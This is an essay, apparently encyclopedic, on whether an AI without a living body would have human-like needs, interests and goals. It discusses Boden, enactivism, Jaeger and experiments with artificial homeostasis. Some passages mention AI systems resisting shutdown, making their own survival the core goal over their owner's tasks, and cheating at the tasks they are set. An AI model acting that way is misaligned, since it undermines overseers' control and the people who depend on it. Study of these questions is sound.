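# Would an AI without a body have human-like interests and goals?

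## The argument and its terms

Whether an artificial intelligence without a body would have human-like interests and goals is a question in both the philosophy of mind and AI safety, the study of how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it. Humans want food, warmth, company and standing among their peers, and they usually want to stay alive. Evolution explains much of this, because animals that pursued such things tended to leave more descendants. A computer program that reasons and plans but never eats, ages or reproduces does not have this evolutionary history, and some philosophers and scientists conclude that it would not have the same wants. Some also infer that such a program, however intelligent, would have no reason to seize power, improve itself or remake the world.

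People who agree that an AI without a body would differ from humans disagree about how. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, held that computers have no needs and therefore "no real goals". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought an AI could have goals but saw no reason to expect familiar ones. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Language models are AI systems that learn to predict human writing and then, usually, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Other people expect these models to acquire human wants from that writing.

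Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body. It does need grounding, meaning that its symbols get their meaning from something outside the symbols, which they say can be digital. They describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal", hard enough that organisms needed intelligence to manage it.

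Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as what training does to a system, but much of it is about words. One author can deny that any computer has goals and another can say that even a thermostat has one, and the two may still agree about everything the computer and the thermostat will do.

### Three senses of embodiment

"Embodiment" is the most ambiguous term in the argument. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, counted six notions of it in cognitive science and AI. The loosest requires only that a system and its surroundings can each disturb the other. A granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra meets this requirement, because the wind buffets the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Three senses matter for the argument about interests: being a physical machine; having sensors and effectors (parts that act, such as motors) linked to a world; and having a living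 body that must maintain itself.

A chess program runs on a physical chip but has little else that could count as a body. It receives and outputs moves as symbols, and it would play the same game if copied to another computer. Ma and Narayanan would not call running on a chip embodiment, because a computation does not depend on the physical form of the computer that runs it.

A plain chatbot is in much the same position, with text in place of moves. A chatbot that can use a web browser and run code has something like sensors and effectors, though the world they reach is made of files and web pages. Whether that counts as embodiment depends on the definition. Ziemke quotes one researcher who holds that software with no body "in the usual physical sense" can still be embodied in its environment, and also describes the stricter view that only physical things can be embodied.

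A warehouse robot has wheels, cameras, a gripper and a battery, so it is embodied in the mechanical and sensory senses. The classification scheme for AI designs proposed in *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a Binary Stream System-Designation Approach* (2024) counts a system as embodied if it has continuous access to its own condition, such as its battery charge or processor load, and thus has "skin in the game". A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low meets this standard. But if the battery goes flat, someone can recharge the robot and it will work as before, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies.

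The bacterium has no brain and makes no plans but is embodied in all three senses. It has a physical body, receptors that detect chemicals, often a tail that propels it, and a metabolism that keeps rebuilding the cell. Ziemke calls this last kind "organismic" embodiment and traces it to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They define a living system as one whose parts continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them, whereas the parts of a car or a robot are made outside it. Their work contributed to the enactive approach, the view that minds arise from the activity by which living systems maintain themselves.

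Here, "body" means a living body. A purely cognitive system, or disembodied AI, reasons, learns and plans but has no living body. The term fits a chatbot more naturally than a robot that learns and plans routes, but it covers both because neither has a living body, as a bacterium does.

### Needs, interests, drives and goals

A need is something a system must have to keep existing or functioning. A system has an interest in an outcome if that outcome can be good or bad for the system itself. A drive is a built-in push towards a kind of outcome, such as food, safety or status. A goal is an outcome that a system organises its behaviour to bring about, whether or not it feels anything about it. In a healthy animal all four usually occur together, which makes them easy to mistake for one thing.

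A thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, but no evident interests. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy used the thermostat as a test case, partly, he admitted, to provoke. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. A thermostat also has needs, such as an unbroken wire to the furnace, but its goal is unrelated to them, and it does nothing to protect the wire. If the room freezes, that is bad for the people in it, but not evidently for the thermostat.

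Many writers want "goal" to mean more than this. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reserved the term "agentic planning" for systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaZero and MuZero, programs that plan their moves in games such as chess and Go, meet this standard, but thermostats do not. A system can meet it without having feelings or needs. The test is whether treating the system as choosing means to ends predicts its behavior correctly. If it does, doubt about whether the system "actually" plans makes no difference to what it will do.

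The hungry animal shows that need and drive can separate even in flesh. Mice have a small population of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, that become more active as the animal goes without food. Biologists call them AgRP neurons. When experimenters switch these cells on in a mouse that has just eaten its fill, the mouse eats voraciously, as *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* recounts. That is a drive without a need. The converse case is grimmer. According to *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, several laboratories destroyed the cells in adult mice and produced life-threatening anorexia: the animals needed food as much as ever and did not eat. (Not every later experiment found this.)

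Even in an undisturbed animal, the signal does not simply track the shortage. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes how these neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite, and proposes that a longer-lasting chemical signal keeps the animal eating. A drive, then, is a mechanism. This one evolved to serve a need, but it can run when the need is absent and fail when the need is present. So a machine's lack of bodily needs does not by itself settle whether it has anything like drives.

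Engineers have also built robots that regulate themselves somewhat as animals do. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) discusses robots that learned to stay "alive" by keeping internal variables within specified values. This is an artificial version of homeostasis, the regulation of internal conditions within the limits a system can survive. The paper grants that these robots act as if they knew what was important to them, but denies that they recognise anything as important, in the sense of being able to say so. Taken literally, this is a harsh test, since a mouse would fail it too, but the distinction behind it is real. A system can behave in ways that regulate a variable without having an interest, which requires that something be at stake for the system itself.

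A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom warned against confusing instrumental goals with drives. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people do it every year to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. A machine could likewise pursue money or electricity without craving either.

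### The argument in five steps

The argument below is a reconstruction. Its steps come from different debates, and no single author need hold all of them.

1. Human interests and goals arise from living bodies shaped by natural selection.
2. A purely cognitive system has no such body and no such history.
3. So it lacks human-like interests and goals.
4. A system takes up a transformative project only if some interest of its own moves it.
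5. So a purely cognitive system would take up no transformative project.

A transformative project is one that would change the world on a large scale, such as building far more intelligent successors or taking control of resources.

Bostrom supports the argument's opening steps by comparing an artificial mind with an intelligent alien. The alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury and its offspring, or about its reputation if it came from a social species. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, so it could be stranger than the alien.

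Step 2 is true about natural selection, but it can suggest that a program has no formative past at all. One of Ziemke's six notions of embodiment is "historical embodiment", in which a system's present make-up reflects a long history of interaction with its environment. He cites an argument that even a computer program can be embodied in this way, provided it results from self-organisation rather than explicit design. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, so they do have a history of sorts.

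The first two steps also don't establish the third. Something that usually has one cause can still have others. Most people who speak Portuguese grew up with it, for example, but some learned it in classes. To reach step 3, the argument needs a further premise, that only a living, evolved body could produce human-like interests and goals. Bostrom himself suggested that a digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail could be an exception, because it might inherit the motives of the person copied.

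Step 3 can mean at least three things, so people may wrongly think they agree on it. Boden holds the no-goals reading, on which the system has no goals, or none that deserve the name. A milder version is that the system pursues nothing until someone asks it to. Carlsmith allows that a system could plan when it has a task and have no ongoing objectives when it doesn't.

On the alien-goals reading, the system has goals, but they differ from human goals. This reading relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

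The remaining possibility is that an AI has human-like goals but no human-like interests. It might argue to win or resist being switched off because it has picked up the pattern from people, even though nothing that happened would be good or bad for it. McCarthy allowed for something similar in 1979. He thought intelligent behaviour did not require love and hate, but that programmers could probably make computers exhibit them if they wanted to.

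Whether the conclusion follows depends on which of these readings is used. If the system has no goals of any kind, step 5 follows almost automatically. If it has alien goals and a stake in them, step 5 does not follow, because step 4 requires only that the system have some interest of its own, not a human one. If it has human-like goals but no stake in them, the result depends on what "interest" means in step 4. If "interest" means a stake, the conclusion follows, but step 4 itself looks doubtful, because a thermostat heats a house without having any stake in doing so. If "interest" means only a goal, step 4 is far more plausible, but it no longer rules the system out.

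Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent on a server, with a human partner who gives it the goal of making a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as code fixes or small software tools, compares the returns and expands whatever pays best. The human moves the money and gets past the website checks that block bots, but every idea has to come from the agent. The case is hypothetical, and earning money online is a much smaller project than remaking the world, but it shows how much an agent could, in principle, do on its own initiative to pursue a goal someone else gave it. Anyone defending step 4 has to explain why larger projects would be different. One possible explanation is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, a lack of motive or a contrary motive that stops a system from using its capacity to create more intelligent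 systems.

### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text and have the network predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm changes the weights to make the right continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage, known as pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody has written a goal into the resulting "base model", and nothing in the process has rewarded it for staying in existence. But a great deal of the text comes from people who wanted things, and a network that predicts well what a jealous or frightened person would write next must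 have captured something of how such people think.

Post-training then turns the base model into a usable product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's own outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. The reward may depend on human preferences or, for tasks like mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers can also connect the finished model to a memory, a browser and other tools, so that it works as an agent that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. The agent's goal often comes from a user, who types it in ordinary language.

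## Whether having goals requires the needs of a living body

On Boden's view, a goal that a user gives to an AI agent still belongs to the user, however long the agent works towards it, because the outcome doesn't matter to the agent. In *Robot says*, an essay adapted from her 2018 lecture, Boden wrote that nothing matters to AI systems. She compared them to John Marcher, the main character of Henry James's novella *The Beast in the Jungle*. Marcher believes that something sets him apart from other people and learns too late what it is: nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the friend he has dutifully helped for years.

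### Boden's argument

Boden's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People care about things because they have needs.
2. People accept a goal only in relation to their needs.
3. Computers have no needs.
4. So computers cannot care about anything, and they have no real goals.

The needs Boden had in mind go well beyond food. Her essay, which the blogger Rhys Taylor quotes at length in *AI: lack of goals is a symptom of the problem* (2018), borrows the hierarchy that the psychologist Abraham Maslow drew up in 1943: biological needs, then safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualisation, or personal growth and fulfilment. Goals vary far more than needs do. Boden imagined a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to impress Lady Bracknell with cucumber sandwiches, test the loaf for ergot poisoning, or put it in a still life. His immediate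 goal is the same each time, and Boden thought that each of these reasons ultimately goes back to something he needs.

She found nothing comparable in computers. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo felt no satisfaction when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whereas Garry Kasparov took it very badly when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her description of a computer's goals as "empty of feeling". She added that a computer always pursues its goals because of some person's goals, so she held users, makers and sellers responsible for what AI systems do.

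The point about where goals come from is weaker than it looks, because people also inherit many of their goals from the surrounding culture, as Boden herself said. A goal supplied by a parent or teacher can still be a person's own. One of Taylor's readers went further and remarked that no human chose to feel hunger, any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat. Boden's account implies that an inherited goal becomes a person's own through its connection with that person's needs, so the argument depends on the claim that computers have no needs.

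In an interview for The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden said another reason she didn't expect robots to take over was that she didn't think they would be intelligent enough. The argument from needs, if it works, applies to a machine of any intelligence.

### Metabolism and concern

Hans Jonas had earlier tried to explain why living things would differ from machines in this way. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he started from metabolism. Unlike the fuel an engine burns, an animal's food becomes part of its body. The animal constantly loses matter and must replace it to survive. An organism that stops altogether is dead, whereas an engine can stand idle for a year and still be an engine. (Dried-out tardigrades complicate this claim, because they can survive for years with almost no metabolism.) Jonas concluded that organisms, unlike engines,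 are concerned with their own existence.

Jonas saw the beginnings of this concern in irritability, the capacity of living tissue to respond to a stimulus. In *Computers Don't Actually Do Anything*, the philosopher Alva Noë quotes Jonas's description of irritability as "the germ" of having a world. Noë adds that something is always disturbing people, like a pebble in the shoe, and that without disturbance there would be no goals or tasks.

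Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that because people have bodies and needs, they encounter things as already useful, threatening or irrelevant. A computer, by contrast, needed a programmer to give it explicit objectives, and could then check its progress against them. A person can feel a need without knowing what would satisfy it, and may find out only by satisfying it. Dreyfus's description of computers fits a language model less well, because training leaves it no list of objectives to consult. But a language model has no bodily needs either, so his main objection would still apply. The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar objection when he wrote that "computers don't give a damn" in a 1979 essay quoted in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*.

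### From self-production to value

It is easier to describe an organism as concerned about itself than to show that it is. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) recount that since Kant it has been customary to treat purposes in nature as something the observer adds, so that an organism only behaves *as if* it had aims. They thought organisms had purposes of their own, and looked for the source in autopoiesis, or self-production, Maturana and Varela's name for a living system's continual regeneration of itself.

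Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a loop within a single cell. Metabolism makes the cell's proteins, fats and genetic material. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the regulated conditions inside the cell. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out, and metabolism makes the membrane and transport proteins too. A candle flame also keeps going by consuming fuel, but it doesn't build the structures that sustain it.

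In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist and a leading figure in the enactive approach, noticed a tension in how cells sustain themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* A cell must be open enough to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, or it will starve. But it also needs a barrier to remain distinct from its surroundings, or it will dissolve. The right amount of openness depends on what is outside and what the cell is short of at the time, so the cell has to keep adjusting in response to both its surroundings and its own condition. On the enactive view, this makes it a rudimentary agent.

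Value is supposed to come from precariousness, meaning that the parts of a living body depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, and nothing guarantees that this will continue. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps keep the whole process going, and strong acid is bad for it because it stops the process. This standard comes from the bacterium itself, so nobody had to choose it. Di Paolo concludes that a body organised in this way "intrinsically cares".

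The enactive account explains well how something could have a stake without a designer, but it stretches the word "cares". A bacterium swimming towards sugar has something to lose and probably feels nothing. Boden's examples of caring are people like Kasparov, who felt his defeat keenly. Grass has needs by her definition because it is a living organism, but it presumably doesn't mind being cut. The enactive account explains how a cell can have needs, but it would take much more to explain why Kasparov cared about losing.

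One could also ask why continuing to exist should count as good for a thing. Rust can destroy a bridge, but few people think that rust is bad *for the bridge*. The natural enactive reply is that a cell acts to keep itself going, whereas a bridge does nothing about its rust. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it makes the distinction depend heavily on self-regulation, which engineers can build into machines.

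### Di Paolo's robot

Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would need a body to care about its survival. By this he meant that it would need the right organisation, which he doesn't think requires flesh or a human shape. He calls such a machine a "free artifact" and imagines a robot that knows a behaviour only by doing it, so its skills weaken when it doesn't use them. Acting can also make it overheat, so it needs those skills to keep its temperature and energy within limits.

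To add detail to the example, suppose the robot has to walk to a charger and find shade when it is hot. If it practises walking all day, it overheats, but if it stands still all day, it starts to forget how to walk and then can't reach the charger. The right balance changes with the weather, the battery and how much its skills have faded. Carrying a box for its owner also affects this balance, because it produces heat and takes time from other skills. Di Paolo imagines the robot asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. In his view, survival would be the robot's core goal, not just a means to finishing its owner's tasks.

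A warehouse robot with a rechargeable battery is quite different from a living body, and a language model is even more different, because nothing it writes affects whether the model stays intact. To be autonomous in Di Paolo's sense, the model would have to maintain itself through its output, and writing the wrong words would have to damage it.

Some of the robot's features would be easy to imitate. A programmer could make unused skills fade with a few lines of code, and computer chips already slow down when they get hot. But if the owner backed up the robot's skills every night, the robot might behave exactly as before and yet no longer have much to lose. So whether it has something at stake depends partly on facts that may not show in its behaviour.

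### Jaeger's objection to algorithms

Johannes Jaeger, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, is much stricter than Di Paolo and argues that no algorithm can be a true agent, even when it controls a robot. Nobody assigned an organism its first goal, which is to stay alive, but an algorithm's goals always come from outside, he says, because people supply its instructions, data and environment. Machine learning makes this harder to see because people specify the goal indirectly, but a language model still has the task of completing text. Jaeger wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry".

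Jaeger grants that programmers can imitate autopoiesis, or self-production. John von Neumann's work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, introduced self-producing patterns, and some formal systems let a program rewrite its own rules. Jaeger doubts that any such simulation could capture everything an organism can do, but his main reason for denying that programs have agency is the separation of software from hardware. Engineers keep the two apart so that one computer can run many different programs, and a program doesn't build the chip it runs on. A cell has no such division. Its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes work only after they fold, in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and that the genes don't spell out.

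All this is true of cells and chips, but it shows only that algorithms don't manufacture themselves. Jaeger also needs the premise that a system must manufacture itself to have goals of its own, which is the point in dispute. *Machine wanting* offers an account of goals that doesn't depend on metabolism. It describes a goal-directed thing as a small entity inside a larger field, which directs the entity but leaves it some freedom to stray and return. Human wanting probably involves such a mechanism inside a neural field. The arrangement can be virtual in principle, so ordinary computers might simulate behaviour driven by wants. The paper suggests, however, that a physical version may work better and require new hardware.

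Jaeger's contrast between internal and external goals is clearest for survival, because staying alive is what a self-manufacturing system does. But he notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring or relatives, and he explains most such cases by natural selection. In those cases, the goal comes from the organism's evolutionary history and works against its own survival. If a goal from evolution can belong to an animal, it takes a further argument to show that a goal from training could never belong to a machine.

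### Whether only organisms have needs

Boden denied that computers have needs, partly as a matter of definition. She wrote that needs belong to "autonomously existing systems", meaning living organisms, and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to artefacts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, and Boden accused him of assuming that AI systems could care about anything. Taylor replied that Boden was assuming they couldn't. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities made a similar complaint about social needs, arguing that computers can already talk to people and that ruling this out as not really social risks begging the question.

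The enactive account could help justify Boden's definition, since a bacterium maintains itself while a computer relies on technicians. This difference is a better reason for the definition than simply asserting that artefacts can't have needs. But it is a fact about the computers people have built so far, and it doesn't rule out a machine that maintains itself.

The idea of need is also a problem for the human half of the argument. If needs are only what people must have to stay alive and healthy, many human goals have little to do with them. One of the men in Boden's bread queue plans to eat 50 loaves to get into *The Guinness Book of Records*, which is unlikely to improve his health. Boden could say that he needs esteem or self-actualisation, but those categories are so broad that almost any goal would fit. And if a goal can be based on a need for fulfilment, it is less obvious why having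 goals requires a living body.

In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Carlos Montemayor takes a deliberately broad view of needs, counting cognitive, emotional and rational needs alongside biological ones. A cognitive need can be a problem that an agent has to solve to maintain its well-being and develop its independence. Like Boden, he thinks current AI lacks something important. A system could match or beat human performance without being autonomous, because it would have no motives linking its performance to satisfying its needs. But he allows that a future AI with a genuine capacity for attention, the ability to pick out what is relevant to its needs, might be autonomous even without consciousness. So one can keep Boden's connection between needs and agency without limiting it to living things.

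Perhaps feeling matters more than need. Conscious Entities responds with an old dilemma. If the feeling of hunger helps make people eat, it is part of the natural world, and machines could in principle have it. If it has no effect, it can't be what motivates people. The first half doesn't show that a computer could have the feeling. Digestion is part of the natural world too, yet no program digests anything, so a feeling might also be physical and beyond a computer. The second half is harder to reject. Whatever makes a hungry animal look for food must have effects, and something in a machine might have similar effects without any feeling.

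### Building machines with needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested deliberately giving machines needs. They observed that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rarely say whose goals they mean. They thought an intelligent agent should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as organisms do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their plan for a robot that can sense danger to its own existence and would have to develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to survive.

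Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a very simple version in software. Their program classified images of handwritten digits. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, it could "ingest" or reject the current digit. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, which controls how much it changes in response to errors, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. The program simulated both choices and took the one that would make it do better on the images it had just seen. The researchers kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs of digits, so that a picture of a zero might start to count as a nine.

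When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary program with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. When the researchers swapped labels about once every 100 images, the ordinary program fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. It had found a higher learning rate, which let it replace outdated labels faster, though it was slow to lower the rate when the labels became stable. The researchers got similar results with pictures of clothing. They did not compare their program with standard methods for adjusting learning rates.

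The result shows that this kind of self-regulation can be useful, but the program probably had no need in Boden's sense. Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems for regulating arbitrary values that someone had labelled "homeostatic", whereas their program's learning rate affects its own ability to make good decisions. This is a real difference, but a program with a bad learning rate only performs badly and doesn't cease to exist. Its designers also chose accuracy as the standard for its decisions. And in the published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on how the program classifies it, so a 2 mistaken for a 7 has the effect of a 7. By contrast, a poisonous mushroom still poisons an animal that mistakes it for an edible one.

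In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) came closer to putting the agents' survival at stake. In their simplest experiment, two simulated agents each had either high or low energy, and an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at every step. One agent, called the possessor, controlled the food and could either eat it or pass it to its partner, which couldn't do anything for itself. If either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, the run ended for both.

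The possessor learned through rewards that depended on its "drive", *D*, a measure of how undesirable its condition was. The reward was proportional to the fall in *D* from one step to the next:

*r*ₜ₊₁ = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁)

Here β is a positive constant. In this experiment *D* was about 0.05 when the possessor had high energy and about 3 when it had low energy. Going from low to high therefore earned a reward, and falling back cost the same amount. In some versions the possessor could see its partner's energy. In others, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

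*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

A possessor with only its own drive rarely passed food to its partner, even when it could see that the partner was low on energy. When its drive included the partner's, it shared food often, and if it could also see the partner's energy, it gave food more selectively, when the partner was low. The same pattern held in a larger world where the possessor had to carry food to its partner. In one version of that world, the possessor had to infer its partner's energy from outward signs. Pairs lasted roughly 2,100 to 2,800 steps when the drives were connected, but about 350 when the possessor only received information about its partner.

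In the first experiment, the partner's collapse also ended the run for the possessor, but a possessor with only its own drive still let the partner collapse. Yoshida and Man based its reward on reducing *D* and included no separate penalty for the run ending. The agent learned to keep *D* low, which is different from learning to stay in existence. It had a goal in the behavioural sense, and that goal changed when the researchers changed the formula.

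Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a more ambitious proposal: to build agents whose surroundings can damage their sensors, their effectors and even the way they choose actions. Unless it acted to prevent this, such an agent would also drift towards a state from which it couldn't recover. Ordinary simulated "deaths" don't count, because the program starts again. They argue that an agent in this position would try to keep as many future options open as possible. Since other agents can widen or narrow those options, it could come to care for them too, without anyone imposing that value on it.

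Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's results in support, but the results don't support them very well. Yoshida and Man also tried a two-dimensional world in which either agent could have an accident and be unable to move until the other brought it food. Although each agent might one day need the other's help, helping didn't emerge until the researchers connected the agents' drives. Another experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite supports them better. Its agent tried to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible. It had no explicit aim of helping anyone and got no reward for another's welfare. It still gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move about more, but only when its representation of the world included the pet's states.

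Researchers are still working on artificial needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), for example, discusses agents whose estimates of their own internal state would provide their main reward and help control their behaviour. Jaeger would presumably regard all such needs as simulated, while Di Paolo's view allows that a machine could have real ones if it were organised in the right way. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, though they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be worse.

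### Goals without caring

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whether or not it cared about winning. An opponent can usefully assume that it will defend its position and exploit mistakes, even if the program feels nothing. In reply to the argument about caring, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly argues that an AI can have goals and carry them out without caring in the usual sense, because optimisation can supply the drive.

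A reader of Conscious Entities cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether machines can think to asking whether submarines can swim. The reader replied that a submarine can sink your boat whether or not we call what it does swimming.

Some defenders of the biological view accept that something could behave as if it cared without caring. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) maintains that organisms have values because their metabolism makes them vulnerable. It also discusses Nasuto and Bishop's thought experiment about a "zombie mouse", which avoids predators, looks for food and finds its way around exactly as a real mouse does but has no inner life or genuine agency. The paper says that the mouse's behaviour would be real but that it would understand nothing. People would still need to keep their food away from such a mouse, because it would behave like a real one.

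Boden's argument is therefore much stronger as an argument about caring than about pursuing goals. If a system has a stake in what happens only when it must keep maintaining itself to survive, today's AI systems have no stake, and if caring also requires feeling, even a machine that maintained itself might not care. But we can't infer from this which outcomes a system will pursue or how persistently. A lack of needs may be a reason to doubt that a machine would start looking after itself without being instructed or trained to, though it isn't a reason to expect the machine to give up easily on a goal it already has.

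Harvey (2024) argues, more reassuringly, that people have developed AI mostly as tools with no motivations of their own, so the blame for any risk lies entirely with the human users, and "the robots could not care less". He may be right about blame, but a tool can still do things its user didn't intend. Conscious Entities points out that learning systems often find ways to cheat at the tasks people set them, and asks whether a self-driving car might try to avoid collisions by forcing every other vehicle off the road. Such a car could endanger other drivers without caring about them or about avoiding collisions.

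## Whether a mind without bodily values can tell what matters

A self-driving car that doesn't care about collisions can still avoid them, because its designers chose collisions as the thing to watch for. Another objection to disembodied AI is that, when nobody has made that choice, a system without hunger, fear or memories of embarrassment couldn't tell which facts matter, because these are what direct a person's attention. According to this objection, such a system might answer questions well but could never decide for itself what to do. Unlike Boden's claim about caring, this is a claim about competence, so some of it can be checked against what machines do.

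### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

The psychologist Ulric Neisser raised an early version of the objection in 1963. He argued that human thought is part of a process of growth, never entirely loses its connection with emotion, and almost always serves many motives at once. He found none of these features in any existing or planned computer program. Most programs of the time had one overriding goal, such as proving a theorem, while a person proving a theorem may also want to impress a colleague and get home for dinner.

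Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought this was a fair description of the programs. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he left growth for another paper and tried to fit emotion and multiple motives into a theory of the mind as an information processor. He was writing about human behaviour, not the abilities of computers, but he described his mechanisms in terms a programmer could use.

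Simon assumed that a mind can do only a few things at a time. The obvious way to run such a mind is as a hierarchy of routines. To reach the 1400 block, for example, a person walks one block, crosses an intersection and repeats this until the right number appears. Every step serves the goal at the top, so the system looks single-minded. The simplest way to add more goals is a queue. A person who gets hungry while busy looks for food only after the current job ends, whether because it has succeeded, the result is good enough, time has run out or every method has failed. A queue works only if the goals leave plenty of spare time and each one arises well before it must be met. An animal that felt hungry only an hour before starving, for example, would have to live very close to its food.

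A single goal can also have several criteria. Simon's example was a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon thought dining in his dinner jacket was as good a description of the man's goal as satisfying his hunger.

Queues can't handle sudden dangers such as a flying stone, so Simon added an interrupt system. Part of the mind watches for urgent needs while the rest works, and it can suspend the current routine when one arises. Hunger and thirst grow with the hours of deprivation and interrupt once they pass a threshold. A worrying memory can interrupt too. Simon identified much of what people call emotion with this system. For example, a novice cyclist trying to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice, both the interruptions and the signs of emotion become rarer.

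This answers Neisser's point about multiple motives, at least in outline. It explains emotion less well, because Simon largely ignored the feelings that accompany an interruption. The scheme also needs something to set the thresholds. Evolution did this for hunger, and experience adjusts the cyclist's, but a programmer would have to choose a machine's starting values or find a way for it to learn them. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) built on Simon's work and stressed that people have several independent motives, so no single top-level goal explains everything they do. This makes the thresholds harder to set, because a programmer can't calculate from one goal how much each motive should count. As late as 2020, O'Reilly still thought, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, that the usual AI frameworks did not capture motivation well.

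### The frame problem

Built-in alarms work when the designer knows in advance what will matter, but in ordinary life almost anything might. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a version of this difficulty when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. A program that reasons about painting a door must be told that the door will change colour, but also that it will stay where it is and that the window will stay shut, because these facts don't follow logically from the description of the painting. With *m* possible actions and *n* properties of the world, a programmer may need almost *m* × *n* statements just to say what doesn't change, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem, and logicians later found much more compact ways to handle it.

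Philosophers use the name for the broader problem of how a system can find the few things it knows that are relevant to its situation without first checking everything else. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls. A third robot can recognise irrelevant consequences, but it is still outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore when the bomb goes off.

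A person would look at the bomb. One explanation is that having a vulnerable body makes some things stand out as important before any reasoning begins.

### Heylighen's brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen used this kind of explanation in 2012 against Chalmers's argument that AI systems might design ever more intelligent successors. His paper, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, compared an AI that thinks in isolation to the philosophers' imaginary brain kept alive in a tank. Heylighen traced human values to evolution, culture and personal experience. Evolution has made burns hurt, for example, while a culture may teach people that a funeral matters more than a football match, and experience teaches them whose warnings to take seriously. He argued that a system with none of this has no basis for treating one fact or problem as more important than another, so it waits for someone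 to ask it a question. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people and machines, which would still have human values to draw on.

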